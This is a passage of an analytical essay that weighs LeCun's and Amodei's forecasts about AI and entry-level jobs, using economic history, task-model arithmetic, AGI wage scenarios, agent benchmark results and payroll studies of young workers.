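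Capacity also reported that LeCun had called Amodei's "20 per cent job-loss prediction" "ridiculously stupid". Amodei's 20% was the top of a range for the unemployment rate, not the share of jobs lost. Losing 20% of American jobs would mean losing about 32 million, while roughly 26 million losses could bring unemployment to 20%. In the same article, Capacity softened Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs, writing that as many as half "could be affected". That wording would include a junior analyst who keeps her job and uses AI every day.

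## Why past technology did not cause lasting mass unemployment

LeCun's argument from history, in the replies that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past technologies made people more productive and displaced or eliminated some occupations.
2. None of them caused long-term mass unemployment.
3. AI is another technology of the same kind.
4. So AI will not cause long-term mass unemployment either.

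Amodei disputes the third premise, which depends on what AI can do. The first two are mostly right. But history is a guide to the future only if whatever put people back to work in the past still operates.

### The lump of labor

When machines raise productivity, somebody's income goes up. People spend the extra income, and because human wants have no obvious limit, the spending creates more work. This is the standard reply to the common fear that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so each task a machine takes leaves less for people. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, trace the reply to David Schloss, a British economist who in 1891 mocked the idea of a fixed amount of work as the "theory of the Lump of Labour".

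David Autor, one of the five economists LeCun recommended, and his co-authors think this reply is weaker than it looks, because the extra spending might go to things that machines make. Demand for labor keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of national income holds steady. It did for much of the twentieth century, but in the United States it has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth, since the early 2000s. Schloss was right that the amount of work isn't fixed, but that doesn't mean there will always be enough of it for people to do at good wages.

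### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, offer a more careful account. Daron Acemoglu is another of LeCun's five. In their model, producing anything means completing a set of tasks, and either people or machines do each one. Total pay equals the value of output multiplied by labor's share of it, and technology affects total pay in three ways:

- **Displacement.** Machines take over tasks that people did, so labor's share falls.
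- **Productivity.** Production gets cheaper and output grows, which raises demand for people in the tasks they still do.
- **New-task creation.** Work appears that did not exist before and in which people have the advantage over machines, so labor's share rises again. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "reinstatement".

The table follows an invented economy through the three effects, one at a time.

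| Stage | Output | Labor's share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Machines take over some tasks | 100 | 54% | 54 |
| Lower costs raise output by 5% | 105 | 54% | 56.7 |
| New tasks appear | 105 | 58% | 60.9 |

Without the new tasks, output would have to grow by 11% to bring total pay back to 60. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces is therefore the worst kind for workers, because it adds little to output, while a much more productive machine would displace just as many of them but add a lot.

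The three effects do not necessarily balance in the model. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to separate them and found that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, new-task creation had weakened, and productivity had grown more slowly.

Total pay is the number of workers multiplied by the average wage, so it can fall because there are fewer jobs or because wages are lower. Only a loss of jobs would count against LeCun's second premise.

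### When cheaper work means more jobs

The same question arises for a single occupation. If software lets each translator do twice as much, the number of translators might halve or grow, depending on how much more translation customers buy when it gets cheaper.

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1.5, a 1% cut in price raises the quantity that customers buy by about 1.5%. Now let output per worker rise by a factor *A*:

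1. Each unit of work takes 1/*A* as much labor as before, and its price falls in proportion, to 1/*A* of the old price.
2. Customers respond by buying *A*^*e* times as much.
3. The number of workers needed is the quantity divided by output per worker, so employment changes by a factor of *A*^*e* / *A*, which is *A*^(*e*−1).

When output per worker doubles, *A* is 2.

| Elasticity *e* | Quantity bought | Employment |
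|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 of the former jobs |
| 1 | 2 times as much | No change |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 1.41 times the former jobs |

The bottom row shows the Jevons paradox. As Lichtenberg explains, the nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. Each engine needed less coal for a given job, but people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power that total consumption grew. In the formula, coal takes the place of workers and *e* is greater than 1.

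The result assumes that wages, quality and the elasticity all stay the same, and some of these assumptions are shaky. The elasticity probably falls as people own more of a product. If the price of shirts halves, someone who owns two may buy many more, but someone who owns thirty probably won't.

The price also has to fall as far as productivity rises. If wages are half of a firm's costs, doubling output per worker cuts the cost of each unit by only a quarter. If the price falls by the same amount and *e* is 1.5, employment still drops to about 77% of its old level, and *e* would have to be about 2.4 to keep jobs steady. If the firm leaves its price unchanged and keeps the savings as profit, customers buy no more than before and half the jobs disappear.

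Finally, producing each unit of output must still take some human work. If a machine does the whole job, no increase in demand will bring the workers back.

In Amodei's example from May 2026, AI automates 90% of a job, so *A* is 10. Employment then halves if *e* is about 0.7. If AI only doubles output per worker, employment halves only if *e* is zero, meaning that customers want no more of the work however far its price falls. Neither Amodei nor LeCun seems to have estimated *e* for junior office work, though much of their disagreement depends on it.

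The Jevons paradox also matters less to LeCun's argument than it might appear, because his second premise is about the whole economy. When *e* is 0.5, customers pay half the old price for 1.41 times as much work, so they spend 71% of what they used to. If they spend the other 29% on things that people make at similar wages, that spending pays for about as many jobs as the occupation lost. When *e* is 1.5, customers spend 41% more on the cheaper service and have less left for everything else, so some of the occupation's new jobs replace jobs elsewhere. An economy can therefore avoid mass unemployment without the Jevons paradox, provided that people spend what they save and workers can move to the jobs that this spending supports.

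### The telephone operators

American telephone companies put both conditions to a severe test when they automated the switchboard. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Over the next two decades AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the national network, and callers began dialing themselves.

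Telephone operation is probably the closest historical parallel to Amodei's forecast, since it was an entry-level job that a machine largely eliminated. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied 2,845 towns and cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 switched to dial service by 1940. The dates varied for reasons that often had little to do with the local economy, so they could compare places with and without the machines. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

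After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50–80%. The lost jobs made up about 2% of employment among the young, white, American-born women the companies mostly hired. Feigenbaum and Gross think that, because turnover was high, the change may have removed a potential first job for as many as 10–15% of the women in the most affected age groups.

The effect on a woman depended on whether she already worked as a telephone operator. To follow operators for ten years, including many who changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross matched census records to family trees from a genealogy website. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial service with operators elsewhere and with similar working women in the same neighborhoods. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working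 if their city had switched. Among operators of all ages who still worked, those from cities that switched were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

Similarly, in a small official survey from the time, 51 of 78 displaced operators in two cities had work a year later, 18 of them back at the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterward.

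Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. About 40% of them were employed, and automation raised that rate by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, which is effectively zero. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working in restaurants rose by 0.8. Women in their early twenties tended to move into office work at similar pay, while teenagers more often waited tables for lower pay.

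The estimate of zero has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points either way, and the lost operator jobs came to only 0.66 points on the same scale. By the usual statistical standard, the data can't quite rule out that none of those jobs were replaced, though the growth of other occupations makes that unlikely. The effect on pay is harder to judge, because Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages but could not exclude a change of 10% in either direction.

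Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as when doctors began to hire medical stenographers. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence of new-task creation. They suggest that some employers had wanted such workers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for them. Cheaper telephone service did not drive the recovery, since telephone companies usually raised their rates when they installed dial equipment. Dialing also saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, so the task model's productivity effect was close to zero.

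Employment among young women did not recover everywhere. In cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, it fell after the switch to dial, and it fell more where the local slump was worse. The 1930s also complicate LeCun's second premise, because the United States had mass unemployment for years. Economists mostly blame bank failures and a collapse in spending, so the premise still holds as a claim about causes. But the operators' experience suggests that a technology that does little harm to employment in a healthy economy can add to unemployment in a depressed one.

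### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

A single occupation can't show that new-task creation works across an economy. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it for the whole United States. They estimate that roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its records since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

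Autor and his co-authors identified new job titles by comparing successive editions of an index that census clerks use to classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. The Census Bureau adds a title when enough people report it, and the researchers discarded titles that had only been reworded. "Airplane designer" entered in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. "Sommelier" entered only in 2010, although people had been recommending wine in restaurants for much longer. A new title can therefore mean that an old specialty became common rather than that a new job was invented, though this is still new demand for labor.

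The 60% figure is probably too high. The index lists job titles but not how many people hold them, so the researchers assumed that if 5% of an occupation's titles were new, 5% of its workers held new jobs. In 2026 the same four economists used confidential census data to count people directly and found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. The older method would have put the share at about one in three. If it overstates the share since 1940 by the same proportion, the true figure is about a third. That estimate is probably too low, because jobs introduced in the 1940s and 1950s have had more time to gain workers. Even a third would mean the economy has added a great deal of new work since 1940.

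New work has not gone to everyone equally, however. From 1940 to 1980, much of it was in factories and offices at middling pay. Since 1980, it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, and people without a college education have largely been limited to the services. The direct count also shows that workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new jobs and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. That fits what happened to the operators, when the young adapted and the older women lost out. This pattern is mildly encouraging for today's graduates, who are young and educated, as long as AI creates new work that suits them.

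New work does not appear automatically wherever machines take over tasks. Autor and colleagues used the text of American patents to separate inventions that replace workers' tasks from inventions that improve or extend what an occupation produces. New job titles followed inventions that improved or extended output, but not those that replaced tasks, which reduced employment in the occupations they affected. This is consistent with the evidence on telephone operators, because the jobs that replaced theirs were in other occupations. The harm from task-replacing inventions also seems to have grown since 1980 without a matching rise in the benefits of the other kind, though the researchers warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

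### Wages in early industrial Britain

The Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of machines displacing people whose descendants eventually prospered, but for decades wages grew much more slowly than output. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described its poverty in 1845, around the time it was ending.

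| Period | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

On these figures, someone who started work at 20 in 1800 would have turned 50 with average real wages the same as when they started, while output per worker had grown by about a fifth. Allen argues that the new technology needed a lot of capital, which raised profits at the expense of wages. Factory owners saved and invested those profits, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity.

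Crafts (2020) disputes this account in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. Using newer estimates of national output, he found a much smaller gap between output and wage growth. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and real wages by about 12%. Since both grew slowly, factory owners had little gain to keep from their workers. Crafts also found that labor's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen's data show a fall to 44%.

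Crafts and Allen disagree about labor's share partly because Crafts adjusted wages for the prices of what Britain produced, while Allen used the prices of what workers bought. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, and much of it was exported. Workers' pay kept up with output when measured against the prices of the goods they made, but lagged when measured against the cost of living. Crafts's method seems better for working out who received the income, and Allen's is the better guide to how workers lived.

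Crafts also points to population growth, which rose from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year in the following half-century. In earlier times, growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so he considers a small rise "really quite a good outcome". The machines may have kept wages from falling. Other historians estimate larger wage gains for 1780–1840, of up to 46.5%, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer those estimates.

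Crafts concludes that economists who want a clear case of technology taking income from workers "must look elsewhere", which weakens the common comparison between Engels' pause and AI. But on the wage series that he and Allen both use, wages still rose only about 12% in half a century. Neither measures unemployment, so their work can't confirm LeCun's second premise for this period. It does suggest that the premise could be true of a country where pay hardly improved over a whole working life.

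LeCun allows for "temporary shifts in some jobs", which fairly describes what happened to the economy as a whole after the switchboards closed. But the operators' losses were still visible ten years later. A junior analyst who loses her job to AI and spends the next decade in a lower-paid one would count as employed for nearly all of that time. Wage insurance, which Amodei and Anthropic both support, is meant for people in her position, and the case for it holds even if LeCun is right about unemployment.

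## Whether AI breaks the historical pattern

LeCun's argument from history works only if AI is the same kind of technology as earlier ones, and he told Axios that there was "nothing qualitatively different" about it. Every technology differs from earlier ones in some way, but AI would break the pattern only if its differences stopped displaced people from finding other work. Young women who might once have become telephone operators could find work as typists and waitresses because those occupations were growing and the new switches could not do those jobs.

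### Amodei's reasons for expecting a break

Amodei thinks AI will advance too fast for people to adjust, affect too many fields at once, and also do the new work that appears.

In the task model, speed matters because automation can displace workers before extra output and new tasks make up for the lost work. Amodei expects this displacement to happen very fast. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026).

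But if AI advances fast, output should also grow fast, which helps workers. In the scenario Amodei described to Axios in 2025, the economy grows 10% a year. At that rate, total pay falls only if labor's share of income shrinks by more than an eleventh each year, for instance from 60% to below 54.5% in the first year. The American labor share took about two decades to fall that far. So total pay could avoid falling in Amodei's scenario even as many junior staff lose their jobs, because other workers might earn much more.

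Displaced workers will find it harder to change fields if AI affects many kinds of office work at once. A law graduate could apply to a consulting firm if software took over only junior legal work, but would have fewer alternatives if it also took over junior work in consulting, finance and programming. Amodei also suggests that AI may displace people by ability rather than by trade, as the commentator saanyaojha explains in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. Models went from mediocre to very strong at coding, and if they improve as much at other office work, retraining for a different profession won't help much. Jobs in nursing, construction and restaurants would still remain, however, so the breadth of AI's effect on office work is a stronger reason to expect worse jobs for graduates than to expect no jobs.

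The argument about new tasks is the most serious one for LeCun, because new tasks are what raise labor's share of income again after displacement. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument by comparing AI with the calculator, which replaced people employed to do sums. Those people could retrain for jobs that the calculator couldn't do. The paper says AI "differs qualitatively" because its developers are trying to automate intelligence itself, so it might learn the new jobs too.

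In the invented economy used earlier to explain the task model, new tasks lifted labor's share from 54% to 58% and total pay from 56.7 to 60.9. If machines did half of the new work, labor's share would reach only 56% and total pay 58.8, below the 60 workers earned before automation. If machines did all of it, pay would stay at 56.7 unless output grew further.

Amodei himself offered a counterargument in May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If AI does most of a job very quickly, the part that still needs a person limits how fast the whole job gets done, and that person's time becomes more valuable. This protects workers only while some part of the job still needs them.

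### If machines can do every task, or nearly every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens as the part of work that only people can do shrinks. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task people can do. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by difficulty for a machine. Machines are interchangeable with people on every task up to a certain difficulty, and that limit rises over time. Only people can do the tasks above it. Production needs all of the tasks, so having plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

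Suppose machines can do a share *Φ* of the tasks, and the economy has *K* units of capital and *L* units of labor:

1. Each automated task gets *K*/*Φ* units of capital, and each remaining task gets *L*/(1−*Φ*) units of labor.
2. As *Φ* rises, capital spreads over more tasks while people crowd into fewer.
3. People earn more than machines as long as labor is the scarcer of the two, meaning that *L*/(1−*Φ*) is smaller than *K*/*Φ*.
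4. The two amounts become equal when *Φ* reaches *K*/(*K*+*L*). From then on, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine, and wages fall to the machine's level.

One of their examples assumes ten units of capital for every unit of labor and tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Their equations then give these results, compared with an economy with no automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
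|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

In this model, automation raises wages for most of the transition. Wages then fall by about 85% while machines take over only another 8% of the tasks. Someone living in this economy at the 80% mark could truthfully say that automation had always raised wages, but would be badly wrong to expect that to continue over the next few years. This is a problem for LeCun's argument even if he has the history right, because in this model a good record would appear shortly before a collapse as well as in an economy that never has one.

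The table keeps the amount of capital fixed. In reality, people save and build more machines, which makes labor scarce again and raises the threshold. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race, taking their 5-year and 20-year dates from a 2023 estimate by Hinton.

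| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, but never all of them | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, while a long tail of harder ones stays human | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

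LeCun's view resembles Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario. Amodei's forecast is probably closest to their "bout of automation" scenario, which they illustrate with AI rapidly automating cognitive jobs. That scenario is also the hardest to reconcile with LeCun's position, because wages collapse for years even though there are always tasks that only people can do.

Society can also choose to reserve some tasks for humans. Korinek and Suh give judges and priests as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even when machines could do every task.

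In the model, wages fall until firms hire everybody, so it rules out unemployment by assumption. LeCun's claim about mass unemployment would therefore hold in all four scenarios, including the two in which wages collapse for good. In a real economy, minimum wages, benefits and people's refusal to work for very little would probably turn part of such a collapse into unemployment.

Two of the model's assumptions favor Amodei's forecast. Firms use a machine as soon as it can do a task, and Korinek and Suh treat every new job as a recombination of small tasks that already existed. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting, reading the result and judging it. If that is right, new jobs won't protect workers for long once machines can do the small tasks. This assumption can't be tested against the historical record because no earlier machine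 could do most of those tasks.

### LeCun's reasons for expecting continuity

LeCun told Axios that new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver the productivity gains people expected. If that period began with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the gains from AI would arrive around the end of 2037, more than seven years after Amodei's forecast period ends.

A delay would help people who already have jobs. If careers in an occupation last 40 years, workers' ages are evenly spread, and firms stop hiring, retirement alone shrinks the occupation by 12.5% in 5 years and 37.5% in 15, so a slow change needs far fewer dismissals. A delay does much less for people trying to enter the occupation, who lose their chance as soon as hiring stops. The expectation of a delay also comes from earlier technologies, so using it to show that AI will follow the old pattern assumes part of the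 conclusion.

His second reason is that people will manage AI agents. He said "everyone is going to be a boss" and that a sense of strategy will matter more than skill in handling staff. In the task model, this is new-task creation. It is plausible, because somebody has to direct the agents and check their work, but that doesn't determine how many bosses a firm needs. If one lawyer with agents can do what a lawyer and four trainees did before, the firm has four fewer jobs. People also usually learn strategy in their first years of work, so the new job may suit the senior lawyer better than the trainees.

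LeCun's third reason is technical. In a lecture on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before his posts about Amodei, he said that language models would not reach human-level intelligence. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argued that machines need a *world model*, a system that predicts how an action will change the world, and that current agents mostly lack one. He thought that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were "on a good path" to human intelligence.

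This is a judgment about AI rather than labor markets, so economists can't check it. Other AI leaders partly agree. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI and might need one or two more breakthroughs, though he gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade.

LeCun may well be right about language models and still wrong about junior office work, because a machine doesn't need human-like intelligence to take somebody's job. The automatic telephone switch replaced operators without it. His examples of what AI can't do are mostly physical, such as housework and driving anywhere without help. At Davos he explained the success of language models by saying that "language is easy", and he granted that they can pass the bar exam and write code. Those tasks are close to what junior lawyers and programmers do. If the physical world is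 the hard part for AI, his view implies that plumbers' jobs are safer than paralegals', which matches the bout of automation scenario in Korinek and Suh's model.

LeCun's technical view does count against Amodei's larger claims, that AI is a general substitute for labor and will be able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years. Even this objection is partly about timing, since LeCun's own company is trying to build the world models he thinks are missing.

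### What AI could do by November 2026

In May, LeCun told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". That claim is now hard to maintain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. Neither task is ordinary office work, though, and the Remote Labor Index is a better guide to that.

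Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

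| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to that standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Out of 240 projects, that is an increase from 6 to about 99 in thirteen months. The increase is good evidence for Amodei's point about speed, and some evidence for breadth, since the projects cover 23 categories of work.

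Better models were only one cause of the improvement. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, explains that a second AI agent now inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. A firm choosing between an agent and a freelancer won't care which of these changes made the agent better.

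The inspecting agent matters for LeCun's idea that everyone will be a boss, because checking an agent's work is a large part of that job. AI isn't good at checking yet. When AI replaced the index's human judges in a test, it overstated the score of one model, GPT-5.5, nearly threefold. People are needed to check for now, but AI developers are trying to automate that task too.

A score of 41.3% does not mean that 41.3% of freelancers, let alone junior analysts, will lose their work. Agents may be completing the lower-paying projects. In October 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, which takes up much of an office job.

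Failed attempts also cost money. If one attempt costs $150, as Fable 5's could in July, trying AI before hiring a person saves money on average only when the project's price exceeds $150 divided by the success rate. That threshold is about $930 at a 16.1% success rate and about $360 at 41.3%. The median project still costs less than either amount. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of checking the work and assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, but it shows how quickly a rising success rate can change the decision. Cheaper attempts would change it faster.

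AI has done less well in tests on an employer's own work. The research group Epoch AI tried models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best model scored 65% on average against Epoch's criteria in October. The following month, six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). This may be partly because a freelance brief includes everything the worker needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the problem is.

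### How fast firms change

Amodei's window of one to five years already allows for a delay in adoption, while LeCun expects that delay to last about 15 years. Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, expects entry-level office work to be lost within 18 months. These forecasts depend on how firms behave at least as much as on what AI can do.

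Firms have been quick to buy AI. A firm can subscribe to Claude in an afternoon, whereas AT&T needed about two decades to put dial equipment in over half of its network. According to AI Power Ranking, the May 2026 index from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, put business adoption at 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. Ramp uses its own customers' payments, so the figures may overstate adoption in the wider economy. They also can't be added together, because a firm may pay both companies.

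Paying for an AI subscription doesn't mean a company has reorganized its work around it. Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the consulting firm Cognizant, told Kahn in January that most businesses had not yet restructured or retrained their staff to use what AI could already do. Cognizant sells help with that restructuring and retraining, but the observation is common.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) turned it into a general thesis that November. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. They had agents write research papers,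 which expert reviewers rejected.

Narayanan and Kapoor went further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, arguing that use lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, which is close to LeCun's view that AI is one more revolution in a series. Their newer essay is mostly a research agenda and calls for more evidence on bottlenecks than it provides. They also want to speed up institutional processes such as drug testing, and removing each bottleneck would shorten the lag that protects existing jobs.

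Organizations' slowness to change may protect junior staff less than other workers. A law firm might need ten years to redesign its work around AI, but it can halve its next intake of trainees with one decision. If it did so before the software could do the trainees' work, though, its partners would soon have to review documents themselves.

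## What employment data show so far

Layoff counts and the unemployment rate can miss a fall in junior hiring, so AI's early effects on junior jobs should be easiest to see in payroll records that include workers' ages. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses such records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. Erik Brynjolfsson is one of the five economists LeCun recommended. The study, first published in August 2025 and revised a year later, is probably the strongest evidence so far that AI is hurting young people's chances of getting office work.

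### The 19% gap among young workers

The revised study covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms throughout and divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Across all ages, they found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

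Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. The table applies the study's percentages to two imaginary groups of 1,000.

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 1,000 | 890 | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

If the exposed occupations had kept pace with less exposed occupations, they would have had 1,100 young workers. They had 890, which is 210 (19%) fewer. The 19% in the study's headline is this shortfall, while employment actually fell 11%. Nearly half of the shortfall comes from growth in less exposed work, such as cleaning, healthcare and manual labor.

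That growth offset only part of the losses. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of this age group's workers in 2022, so an 11% fall there cut the group's total employment by about 6%, and growth elsewhere restored about 4 percentage points. The total fell by 2%, while employment in every older age group rose.

In the same exposed occupations, the number of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. A general slump in office work should have hurt them too, so it is an unlikely explanation. A general slowdown in hiring is harder to rule out, because it would mostly hurt people looking for a first job.

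Reduced hiring accounts for the gap. After 2022, young workers in both exposed and other occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, but firms cut hiring of young workers more in exposed occupations. This matches the start of the process Axios described in May 2025, in which hiring falls before dismissals rise.

The losses also depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether Claude does a task or helps someone do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the task, but not in those where it mostly helps. The link between automation and falling employment weakens steadily with age. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology jobs.

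By the simpler measure the team now prefers, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. This is slower growth than the headlines suggest, because the 13% figure featured in the August 2025 version came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give several reasons for caution.

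Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrank most, to 9 points, when the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brought it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Which figure is closer to AI's effect depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, the smaller figure is closer. But if AI is best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations.

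Exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level, so a return to normal can't explain them. But the boom shows that relative employment in these occupations can rise or fall by more than 10 points for reasons unrelated to language models.

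A third problem is that the pattern is much weaker in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the survey shows a gap of about 2 points between the most and least exposed occupations, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's clients include very few small firms, so some of the missing junior workers may have found work at firms the study doesn't cover.

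But the disagreement is mostly in education, health and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, the industries Amodei talks about most, the survey shows a gap of 21 points and ADP's data show one of 23. Since the survey includes small firms, it seems unlikely that they absorbed most of the missing juniors there, at least up to 2024. The survey's margin of error for these industries is wide, at 14 points either way.

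Other economists explain the same decline differently. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of the early studies, describes work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job postings in AI-exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They argue that the timing fits the rise in interest rates better than the arrival of language models. Morgan Frank and his co-authors found a similar early decline.

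Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation and found that accounting for rates barely changed their estimate. Some industries that are very sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. Their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. The timing is stronger evidence against the explanation. Higher rates are a good explanation for why the decline began in 2022 but a poor one for why it continued into 2026, since the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall.

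Remote work is another possible explanation for the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link weakens greatly when remote work is taken into account, perhaps because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Brynjolfsson's team followed their method as closely as possible on the ADP records and still found the link. Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job advertisements, so the result seems to depend on the data.

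A Brookings review concluded that the evidence was inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups were "premature". It used the 2025 version of the ADP study, before the employment gap for young workers had widened further. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen are nearly as cautious. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revised study, they wrote that no single study, theirs included, is definitive.

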